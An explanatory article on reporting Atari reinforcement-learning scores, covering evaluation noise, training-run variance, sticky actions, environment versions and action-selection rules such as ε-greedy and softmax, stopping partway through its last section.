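# Reporting scores for game-playing reinforcement-learning agents: greedy or sampled play, and variation between training runs

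## What a reported game score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Games are convenient tests because they have built-in scores, and researchers usually report progress in a table comparing the scores of a new algorithm, an old one, and a person. Each score is normally an average over several plays of the game. Some sources of chance vary between plays and others stay fixed, and research groups have differed in which ones they vary. Two published scores for the same algorithm on the same game can therefore differ widely even if neither group made a mistake.

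Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that lets agents play these games. The software, known as ALE, runs the original game code in an emulator, passes the agent's joystick moves to it, and returns the screen image and any change in score. In Breakout, one of the games researchers use most, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and scores points when the ball knocks bricks out of a wall.

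### From a joystick move to a score

A frame in the ALE is a sixtieth of a second of game time. An action is a joystick position with or without the button pressed, which gives eighteen possible actions, of which Breakout needs four (left, right, launch the ball, do nothing). Most agents choose an action only every fourth or fifth frame and repeat it in between, so "200 million frames" of training often means 50 million decisions. An episode is one play of the game, from the reset until the last life is lost or a time limit runs out, and its score is the plain sum of its rewards.

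Agents often train on a reward slightly different from the game's score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm behind many of the numbers below. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1, so Breakout's lower bricks counted as much as its upper ones, which are worth more points in the game. They then tested the agent on the real score.

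A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what is on the screen. Modern agents compute it with a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The network's output depends on the algorithm. DQN produces action values, which estimate the future reward that would follow from taking each action now, with points scored sooner counting more than those scored later. If the ball is dropping to the left, the network might give 4.1 for left, 3.9 for staying put and 3.6 for right. Other algorithms, including A2C and PPO, produce action logits, raw numbers that the softmax formula converts into probabilities, such as 70% left, 20% stay and 10% right.

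An agent that outputs logits or action values can play greedily, always taking the top-rated action, or choose with some randomness. Logits define a probability for each action, and in sampled play the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Action values are not probabilities, so users of DQN usually add randomness with ε-greedy play, in which the agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε (0.05 in the tests of Mnih and colleagues) and the greedy action otherwise.

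A training run starts from random weights and adjusts them over millions of frames until training ends. Experimenters save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, which they can load later for testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to the subspecies, in which some rats are quicker than others. One training run of DQN on Breakout produces a single agent, but the claims in papers are nearly always about the algorithm.

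### Three places where chance enters

Chance can enter a score through the game, if the same action in the same situation does not always lead to the same result, or if episodes begin in different positions. It can enter through the agent's choice of action at test time, if the agent samples or plays ε-greedily. It also enters through training. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) traced the sources in a DQN agent learning Breakout: the random initial weights, the random moves with which the agent explores, the random order in which it revisits stored experience, randomness in the game if there is any, and the arithmetic of the graphics processor, where many operations do not repeat exactly by default. Small differences between runs grow because a learning agent generates its own data. An agent that happens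 to hit a few more balls in its first hour then sees and learns from different screens, which makes its play differ further from that of an otherwise identical agent.

It helps to write this down. Let $S$ be the score of one episode, and let $T$, $A$ and $G$ stand for the chance in training, in the choice of actions at test time and in the game. Two different averages then go by the name of "the score":

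$$J(T) = \mathbb{E}_{A,G}\left[\,S \mid T\,\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{J} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\,J(T)\,\right].$$

$J(T)$ is the average score of one trained agent, and $\bar{J}$ is the algorithm's average over training runs. An experimenter who trains once and tests for 100 episodes estimates $J(T)$. Testing for 10,000 episodes would estimate $J(T)$ very precisely but would not show how the next training run will turn out. Evaluation noise is the spread of scores around $J(T)$ when the same weights play again, and run-to-run variance is the spread of $J(T)$ between training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

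Evaluation noise alone can be very large. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and had each finished agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range that the first level allows. The mean was 209.3 with a standard error (the likely error of the mean) of 3.2. If that standard error is over all 1,000 games, as it seems to be, individual games scattered around the mean by about 100 points. On Q\*bert, the A2C agents' scores formed two clusters, and the mean of about 2,425 fell between them, where few games ended.

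Current papers still report different quantities under the same name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses three trained agents per algorithm with 30 test episodes each, which averages over all three kinds of chance, though with only three training runs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses five runs per game and averages each run's score over the final 10% of training, with no separate test. That average includes the effects of any exploration the agent is still doing, and it covers many slightly different sets of weights instead of one checkpoint. Both methods are defensible, but their scores are not directly comparable.

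### A fixed or a random game, greedy or sampled play

The original console had no source of random numbers, and the ALE inherited this. From a given state of the emulator, a given joystick input always leads to the same next state. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE, offers versions of each game with sticky actions, a setting that sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the new one, and versions without. So whether Breakout is a game of chance depends on which version the experimenter loads. For one finished agent, that leaves four cases:

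| | Greedy play | Sampled or ε-greedy play |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed game, fixed start** | Every episode is the same episode | Episodes differ through the agent's random choices only |
| **Random game** | Episodes differ through the game's randomness only | Episodes differ through both |

In the top left case, running more episodes adds no information. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that repeating a greedy policy 100 times in the fixed ALE yields "100 identical trajectories", so the average is the score of one episode, and the standard deviation of zero does not show how reliable the agent is. Mnih and colleagues faced this problem when they compared DQN with HNeat, which evolves its networks and whose deterministic policies got the same score every time. HNeat's best Breakout score, 52, came from a single repeatable sequence of moves. For DQN they reported both an average over ε-greedy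 play, 168, and the best single episode, 225. Only the best-episode score is the same kind of number as HNeat's, and they kept the averages and best-episode scores in separate parts of their table.

Moving to the top right case stops the repetition, but the random moves also make the agent play worse than its network would without them. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to compare only the networks, so they used a form of the bottom left case. They kept play greedy and the rules of the game fixed, but began each of the 100 test episodes with a different scripted sequence of dozens of actions to vary the starting position. Any difference between two agents' scores then had to come from their weights.

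None of the four cases accounts for chance in training. An agent can play 100 properly varied episodes and still come from an unusually lucky or unlucky training run.

### What a seed does

Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that begins from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed helps another researcher repeat an experiment exactly, but it does not remove the effect of chance on the score. Exact repetition also requires matching hardware and software versions, because differences in either can change the outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues call exact repetition replicability, and distinguish it from reproducibility, where a slightly different experiment reaches the same qualitative result.

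In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained an agent five times with the same seed to hover a simulated drone. All five runs ended with identical weights and a score of 18.43 ± 0.00. Five runs with different seeds scored 18.08 ± 1.27. The zero spread in the first result reflects the simulator's reproducibility, which the experiment was meant to test. It would be badly misleading as a measure of the learning algorithm's variability, because the five identical runs amount to one draw from a distribution with a standard deviation of around 1.3.

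The distribution of scores across training runs need not be a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a small control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Most ended with scores near −450 and a minority near −250, so hardly any agent's score matched the mean of about −425.

### The human-normalised score

A raw score means little to someone who does not know the game, and scores from different games share no scale. The common remedy places each score between two reference points, random play and a human player. *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past* (2018) gives the usual form. If the agent scores $x$ points, random play $r$ and the human $h$, then

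$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{x - r}{h - r}.$$

A human-normalised score puts random play at 0 and a human player at 100. Many papers omit the factor of 100, so the human scores 1. For Breakout, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) lists 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for a professional human player and 401.2 for a later, longer-trained DQN. The agent's normalised score is $100 \times (401.2 - 1.7)/(31.8 - 1.7)$, or 1,327%.

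In Breakout the denominator is only 30.1 points, so each extra point adds more than three percentage points. The reference scores also depend on how the game is started and scored. Nair and colleagues also tested the same DQN from positions in a professional's games, counting only the points the agent won itself. Random play then got 1.6, the human 27.9 and DQN 303.9, which gives a normalized score of 1,149%. The human score also depends on who played and how their play was measured. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner's average over five episodes, while Mnih and colleagues used an expert's median after about two hours of play on each game. In Video Pinball, the human scored less than random play from the professional's positions, so the formula doesn't give a meaningful score.

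### How Atari scores came to travel between papers

Bellemare and colleagues wanted a test of general ability that an algorithm could not pass by being tuned to a single problem. They argued that the problems should be varied, interesting enough to resemble real ones, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Commercial games met all three conditions. After DQN's success the ALE became a standard test, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) mentions hundreds of papers that used it. It is still used for new kinds of system. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on Atari games. It scores a fixed 30 seconds of play because scores for whole games varied too much from run to run.

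Researchers copied scores from earlier papers largely because few groups had the computing resources to retrain competing algorithms. The standard 200 million frames equal about 38 days of continuous play for one run of one game, and the suite has some 60 games. Nair and colleagues put the original DQN's training time at 12 to 14 days per game on one graphics processor. Machado and colleagues found that papers often reused old scores without matching the original test conditions. The amount of computation also led researchers to do fewer runs. Bellemare and colleagues had averaged 30 training runs per game with simple learners that needed little computation, but with deep networks five became common, and some papers use only three.

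Differences in scores can be hard to explain even when the test conditions match. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) rebuilt DQN and followed the original test procedure. Its agent scored 339.3 on Breakout against the original's 401.2, and 6,309 on Seaquest against 5,286. The paper attributes the differences to a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and learning rate. That may well be right, but the paper apparently trained one agent per game, so chance variation between training runs would explain the gaps about as well.

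An experimenter with a finished algorithm therefore still has several choices to make, in roughly this order:

1. Whether the game is random, by what mechanism, and what begins and ends an episode.
2. How the agent picks actions at test time: greedily, ε-greedily (and with what ε), or by sampling from its probabilities.
3. Which checkpoint to score, or which stretch of training, and over how many episodes.
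4. How many training runs to make.
5. How to summarise those runs: the mean, the median, the best one, and with what measure of spread.
6. How to combine games, including whose human score and whose random score to normalise by.
7. Which published scores to set beside the result, given how their authors settled points 1 to 6.

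## Making the game itself unpredictable

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, yet people playing at home seldom met exactly the same game twice. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how the programmers managed this. Many games computed a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value stored in the cartridge and moved one step along it every frame, including during the title screen. Players took varying amounts of time to start, so each game began at a different point in the sequence. Other games used the player's own moves as the source. Adventure, in which a bat steals and hides objects, and River Raid, in which the enemies move erratically, both used random-looking numbers of this sort.

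An agent playing through the ALE supplies none of this variation. Machado and colleagues note that the software includes code to guarantee a single starting configuration, because an ordinary reset can leave the emulator's timers and memory in several different states. Because the same moves at the same frames always end in the same score, an agent can do well by memorising a list of moves (right at frame 60, fire at frame 85, and so on) without using the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, where each move depends on what has just happened. Outside an emulator, exactly the same situation hardly ever recurs, so a memorised list would be useless there, and a high score earned with one is poor evidence that the agent can play.

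### The Brute

Machado and colleagues used the Brute to show how far memorising can go. Some of them had designed this algorithm to exploit determinism and had first described it in 2015. The Brute stores every history from its play, meaning the full list of actions taken and screens seen since the reset. The histories form a tree with the reset as its root. Each action is a branch to the screen that followed it, and a complete episode is a path from the root to a tip. In a fixed game, trying an action once at a given point in the tree shows exactly what it leads to.

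After each episode the Brute works backwards from the tip to the root and updates the value of every action on the path:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \gamma \max_{b}\, \hat q(h',b).$$

Here $h$ is a history, $a$ the action taken there, $r$ the reward that followed, $h'$ the resulting longer history, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later points count for less. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the maximum runs only over actions the Brute has already tried. The result is a lower bound on what is achievable from that history. For example, ignoring the discount, suppose the best known continuation from a history earns 50 more points. If a later episode takes a different action there and earns 70, the history's value becomes 70, and the improvement carries back towards the root.

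In the next episode the Brute usually takes the highest-valued action at each point, replaying the best path found so far, but occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. At a point it has visited $n$ times, the probability of a random action is $\min\{0.05/\log(n+1),\,1\}$. That is about 7% after one visit and 0.7% after a thousand, so the opening moves soon settle and most of the searching happens later in the game. Machado and colleagues argue that such a narrow search works because individual joystick moves matter little in most Atari games. The Brute doesn't generalise at all. It uses the screen only to tell which point in the tree it has reached, and treats nearly identical screens on different branches as unrelated.

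Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) using Blob-PROST features, a simpler learner that uses hand-designed features of the screen instead of a deep network. Each score is the average of the last 100 training episodes, averaged again over 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and 5 for DQN. In the fixed game, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 against 673), but much less on Beam Rider and Seaquest. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing, the Brute scored 1.1 points against DQN's 32.2, probably because a random search rarely makes enough upward moves to reach the other side. In the 2015 work, under a different test procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of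 55 games.

### Sticky actions

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed interferes with the joystick and leaves the game's code alone. They wanted a rule that would need no changes inside the emulator, would depend only on the agent's chosen action and the last action executed, and would not hurt agents that do not rely on determinism. With sticky actions, if $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses at frame $t$ and $A_t$ the one the game receives, then

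$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma,\end{cases}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, normally 0.25. The ALE makes a new draw at every frame, including the frames during which an agent is only repeating an earlier decision.

Take a Breakout agent that has been holding left and now switches to right. With probability 0.75 the paddle responds at once. With probability $0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 19%, the game executes left for one more frame first, and with probability about 4.7% for two more. In general the chance of exactly $k$ extra frames of the old action is

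$$\Pr(K=k) = \varsigma^{k}(1-\varsigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{\varsigma}{1-\varsigma}.$$

With a 0.25 probability of repeating the old action, the mean delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. An agent that decides every fourth frame loses a whole decision only if the old action sticks four times in a row, which happens on average once in 256 changes of action. The rule has no effect if the agent keeps choosing the same action. The delay can exceed one frame because the game repeats the last action it *executed*. If it repeated the last action the agent chose, the new action would always take effect by the second frame.

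According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls. This also makes an agent's scores easier to compare with a human's, since a person could play under the same rule without noticing it.

For a memoriser, small delays add up. A recorded sequence with 10 changes of action has a $0.75^{10}$ chance, about 6%, of running exactly on time. With 50 changes the chance is below one in a million, and an episode of five minutes, the limit in these experiments, contains 3,600 decisions. Machado and colleagues gave the Brute a fair chance to cope: in their version it estimates from its own counts how often each action leads to each screen. But it seldom returns to a long history often enough for the counts to be of any use. They repeated all the training runs with sticky actions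 switched on:

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), fixed | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

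The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and gained 2% on Space Invaders.

Hausknecht and Stone had earlier run a similar test on two agents whose networks came from an evolutionary search, like the HNeat agent that Mnih and colleagues compared with DQN. One had evolved in the fixed games and had in effect memorised sequences. The other had evolved with random actions 0.5% of the time, and it scored less in the fixed games but tolerated noise better. They tested both on 61 games with several kinds of randomness. Replacing even 0.5% of actions with random ones ruined the memorising agent's scores. Repeating the last action with a small probability, which is the sticky-action rule under another name, hurt that agent just as much but had very little effect on the one evolved with noise, and Hausknecht and Stone chose it as the best of the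 three methods they tried. Their evidence is weaker than that of Machado and colleagues, since each result is a single evaluation of agents that had already finished evolving, but the two tests agree on the main point.

### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers have used several other methods, and some leave a memoriser much more room than others.

| Method | What varies | What a memoriser can still do | Main cost |
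|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30, at the start | Learn a separate sequence for each opening | Little or no effect in some games |
| Human starts | Play begins from a position taken from a person's game | Learn a separate sequence for each position | Scores depend on which positions the experimenter picked |
| Random action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the agent's | Very little | One wrong move can be fatal |
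| Random frame skip | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Replay the moves in order, with drifting timing | The agent cannot react in the middle of an action |
| Sticky actions | A new action sometimes takes effect late | Very little | The agent does not learn which action the game executed |

No-op starts and human starts change only the beginning of the episode. After that the game is as deterministic as before, and with at most 30 no-ops there are only 31 openings to learn. Machado and colleagues conclude that methods like the Brute would still do well. They also point out that an agent could keep exploiting bugs that need a perfectly timed sequence of moves, such as one in Q\*bert.

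Hausknecht and Stone's results seem to contradict this, probably because their memoriser was trained differently. They used random waits of up to 499 frames, and the memoriser's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with or without the waits. The memoriser had evolved from one fixed opening and met new ones only in the test, whereas a Brute trained with no-op starts would add each opening to its tree. The long waits also hurt the performance of the agent evolved with noise, so Hausknecht and Stone judged the method too harsh.

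The two papers are harder to reconcile on Freeway. Machado and colleagues cite it as a game where initial no-ops have no effect, but it is presumably among the 60 games where Hausknecht and Stone saw the score change. This may be because waits of up to 499 frames leave much more time for the game to change than waits of 30, but neither paper examines this.

Human starts also change what a score means. An agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over near the end. Any set of starting positions also depends on the judgement of whoever chose them.

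Random action noise stops agents from memorising, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge, so one random hop near the edge can end a careful run. Sticky actions do less harm here. An agent that has just hopped towards the edge can switch to doing nothing while still in the air, and the hop will very likely have stopped repeating by the time the character lands. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay that the agent cannot cancel, where the old action would continue after the landing and push the character off.

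OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, used random frame skip. This method varies only how long each action lasts, and every action still starts immediately. The agent can therefore react instantly when it chooses an action, but it cannot react again until that action ends. The varying durations also make the discounting of future rewards random.

Many researchers kept using no-op starts despite the recommendation of sticky actions. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on an agent called Go-Explore, noted that no-ops were still common in recent papers. It tested the agent with no-ops and sticky actions together, because no-ops might add difficulties that sticky actions do not.

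### The cost to ordinary agents

Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially hurt only the Brute, but in their table Sarsa(λ) also scored lower with sticky actions on all five games, with drops of 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. With 24 runs in each condition, those two drops are far too large to be chance. The 140-point gap on Space Invaders is more than seven times its standard error. DQN's 11% drop on Asterix is only about twice its standard error, with five runs, so it could be noise. Sticky actions therefore seem to have lowered Sarsa(λ)'s scores by a modest but real amount, and may not have lowered DQN's at all.

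They also remark that, across all 60 games, DQN and Sarsa(λ) did worse than in earlier published results only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Those earlier results were obtained under other procedures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sticky actions.

Later tests that switched only sticky actions on and off mostly found lower scores with them on. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, using DQN and Rainbow, a later agent that adds several improvements to DQN. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, though Rainbow did better with them on Space Invaders, and Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN either way. The ranking of algorithms changed in another experiment, where Castro and colleagues replaced each agent's published settings with a common set that included sticky actions. On Seaquest, the best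 agent was C51 under the published settings and IQN under the common ones (both are descendants of DQN). But the common settings also changed when episodes end and how much the agents explore, so sticky actions may not have caused the new ranking.

The most detailed figures come from a stronger agent, MEME. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), its developers trained it on 57 games without sticky actions, using six runs per game, and then again with them, using five. The scores are human-normalised percentages:

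| | Fixed game | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over games, 200 million frames | 3,305 | 2,968 |
| Median over games, 200 million frames | 848 | 831 |
| Mean over games, 1 billion frames | 4,087 | 3,463 |
| Median over games, 1 billion frames | 1,185 | 1,074 |
| Frames needed to beat the human score on every game | 390 million | 505 million |

With sticky actions, MEME's mean score was 10% lower at 200 million frames and 15% lower at a billion. The median, which a few very large scores do not distort, was 2% and 9% lower. MEME still beat the human score on all 57 games, so it was not relying on memorised sequences. Its developers attribute the loss to the way MEME is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. To judge what is unfamiliar, it uses a part of its network trained to identify which action led from one screen to the next. Sticky actions mean that the agent sometimes records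 "left" when the game executed "right", so the network learns from wrong labels. The developers expect that correct labels would remove most of the gap, but they did not test this.

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone had already asked whether the ALE should notify the agent when it overrides an action. They worried that not doing so would hide important information. Under the current rule, the ALE does not notify the agent.

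Even a 10% drop in score can matter when comparing agents. MEME's mean scores in the fixed game and with sticky actions were both compared with the same published mean for MuZero, a rival agent, of 2,856% at 200 million frames. MEME leads by 449 percentage points in the fixed game and by 112 with sticky actions. MuZero's mean can have come from only one of these settings, so one of the comparisons is between scores from different versions of the games.

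The *Atari Benchmark* page in the documentation of SLM Lab, an open-source library of learning algorithms, warns users to expect scores 10 to 40% lower in the newest version of the ALE environments than in older benchmarks. It lists three causes: sticky actions, changes to frame skipping, and stricter rules for ending an episode. It gives no results that separate them, so the range does not estimate the effect of sticky actions alone. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tests sticky actions directly on Atari-5, a set of five games that researchers use to predict results on the whole suite, but its developers made only one run per game without sticky actions and advise caution.

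### Which version of the game

An experimenter normally loads a game by a name such as "ALE/Breakout-v5", and the name fixes the kind of randomness. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page gives the settings behind each name. For Breakout they are:

| Name | Frames per action | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Breakout-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 |
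| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 4 | 0.25 |

The environment names can mislead. "Deterministic" in Deterministic-v0 refers only to the frame skip, and the game is still random because it has sticky actions. Plain v4 has no sticky actions, but its frame skip is random. Since version 0.11 of the software, the Farama Foundation has registered only NoFrameskip-v4 and v5, which cut the number of named environments from 960 to 210. Users can still recreate the others by setting the options themselves. The Farama Foundation describes v5 as following the best practices of Machado and colleagues and NoFrameskip-v4 as the most popular. The game is random in v5 but not in NoFrameskip-v4, so readers can't tell which kind a paper used unless it gives the version.

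Versions and papers also differ in what ends an episode. Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over. The researchers who built DQN ended training episodes at each lost life, to teach the agent to avoid dying, but let test episodes continue. The objection to this is that the agent cannot learn the full consequences of losing a life. Castro and colleagues found that the choice can change reported scores dramatically, though less so for DQN than for Rainbow. A variant tells the agent about each lost life but lets the game continue. *Beyond The Rainbow* tested this variant and concluded that scores obtained with it are not comparable with scores obtained without it. SLM Lab's v5 results use sticky actions but also a life-loss setting of this kind, so they follow only part of Machado and colleagues' advice.

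Time limits vary too. Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after 5 minutes, while MEME's developers stopped them after 30. In games where a good agent can survive indefinitely, the longer limit allows a much higher score.

An episode can also stall at the start. In Breakout, the player must press fire to begin and again after each lost life, and the screen stays frozen until then. A greedy agent that rates any other action highest for that frozen screen will repeat that action until the time limit. Sticky actions do not help, because they only repeat the agent's previous action. An agent that samples its actions will eventually press fire.

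### Randomness of other kinds

Sticky actions only make it uncertain when a chosen action takes effect, so the ball in Breakout still bounces by fixed rules. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) start from the view that an agent can cope with sticky actions and still fail under other kinds of uncertainty, and they modified four Atari games to study several of these. In one version of Breakout, the ball sometimes bounces off a brick without breaking it or scoring. Other versions hide part of the screen or change the rules partway through an episode.

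They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a model of the game and train on its predictions. Each agent trained three times on each version of a game, for 100,000 steps per run, or about two hours of play. On unmodified Breakout, DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 points and STORM 24.2. When random actions replaced 30% of the agents' own, DreamerV3 averaged 8.7 and STORM 9.2. With the unreliable bricks, they averaged 13.8 and 16.4. Results on Bank Heist, in which the player drives through mazes robbing banks, depended more on the kind of uncertainty. On the unmodified game, DreamerV3 scored 562 and STORM 1,016. With the maze walls hidden in three frames out of four, DreamerV3 scored 850 and STORM 43.

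These experiments support the claim about sticky actions only indirectly, because none of them used sticky actions. The test of unreliable controls used random action noise, which is harsher. Barsainyan and colleagues also trained each agent separately on each version, so they measured how well it learns under a given kind of uncertainty but did not check whether it can then handle another kind. The rankings are uncertain as well, because each score comes from three runs and the standard deviation is sometimes larger than half the mean. The results do show that an algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on which kind of randomness the experimenter picks.

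In a separate test of the agents' models, Barsainyan and colleagues repeated one action for 1,000 steps in Bank Heist, first in the ordinary game and then in a version that occasionally teleports the player to another city. The variance of the actual outcomes rose by about 300, but the variance that the two agents' models predicted rose by about 0.01 or less, so the models captured almost none of the added randomness.

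DreamerV3 nevertheless scored well in several altered versions of Bank Heist. It avoided most of the modifications by staying near the gates between cities and robbing nearby banks. This strategy worked because that part of the game was still nearly predictable.

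## Ways of choosing an action at test time

Sticky actions add randomness to the game. The experimenter must also decide how to choose an action from a trained network's output. Greedy, ε-greedy and sampled play from the same checkpoint are three different policies, each with its own average score.

### The rules and their formulas

Let $z(a)$ be the number that the network gives to each of $K$ available actions, whether an action value (DQN) or a logit (A2C and PPO). Greedy selection takes the largest:

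$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a z(a).$$

Greedy play depends only on the order of the numbers, so doubling them all, or adding 10 to each, changes nothing. The same holds for ε-greedy play, which gives the actions these probabilities:

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a = a^{*},\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In Breakout, which has four actions, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 takes its top-rated action 96.25% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time. The first figure is above 95% because the random draw sometimes picks the top-rated action too. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method makes a disastrous action as likely as a harmless one. In Asteroids, for instance, one action moves the player's ship to a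 random spot, possibly on top of an asteroid, and an ε-greedy agent's random moves include it as often as any other.

Softmax selection uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order:

$$\pi_T(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{z(b)/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, an agent trained on logits plays with the same probabilities as in training. The ratio between two actions' probabilities is $e^{(z(a)-z(b))/T}$, so halving the temperature squares every ratio. As $T$ falls towards 0, the agent becomes greedy, and as $T$ grows, its choices approach uniformly random ones.

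An experimenter can also remove the least likely actions before sampling. With a cut-off $\delta$, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\pi_\delta(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(a)\ge\delta]}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(b)\ge\delta]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Variants keep the $k$ likeliest actions, or the fewest actions whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

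For three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0, the rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Softmax, T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, T = 1, actions below 0.1 removed | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Some agents search before they move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by combining tree search with games against itself. Such a program simulates many continuations from the current position and spends most of them on the moves that look best. If $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that began with move $a$, the usual rule is

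$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

This is softmax applied to the logarithm of the visit counts, with $\tau$ as the temperature. If 100 simulations are split 60, 30 and 10 among three moves, then $\tau=1$ gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\tau=0.5$ gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Moves that the search never tried have probability zero, which is a form of trimming.

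### Why a temperature on action values depends on the rewards

The Breakout agent's action values were 4.1 for left, 3.9 for staying put and 3.6 for right, so softmax with $T=1$ gives probabilities of 41%, 34% and 25%. If the experimenter had divided every reward by 10 before training, and the network had learned the game equally well, the values would be 0.41, 0.39 and 0.36. The same temperature would then give 34%, 33% and 32%, which is almost random play. If the rewards were multiplied by 100 instead, left would be about 500 million times as likely as staying put. To keep the agent's behaviour the same, the experimenter has to multiply the temperature by the same factor as the rewards.

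One temperature for a whole suite of Atari games could therefore mean near-random play in a game that awards single points and near-greedy play in one that awards thousands. Clipping rewards, as Mnih and colleagues did in training DQN, removes part of the problem, but action values still depend on how often rewards arrive and how heavily the agent discounts later ones. Elfwing and colleagues clipped rewards and also lowered the temperature during training, from 0.5 to 0.00495 after 200,000 episodes. At that final temperature, the odds of choosing the higher-valued of two actions are about 7.5 to 1 when their values differ by 0.01 and about 24,000 to 1 when they differ by 0.05, so the agent nearly always picks the highest-valued action unless another is almost equal.

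Logits do not have this problem, because training sets their scale by adjusting them until sampling at $T=1$ gives a good score, whatever units the score is in.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, tried a different remedy on DQN agents that had to play unfamiliar levels of simple arcade games. Their "scaled softmax" divides by the range of the action values in the current situation:

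$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\sigma\,\frac{q(a)}{\max_b q(b)-\min_b q(b)}\right).$$

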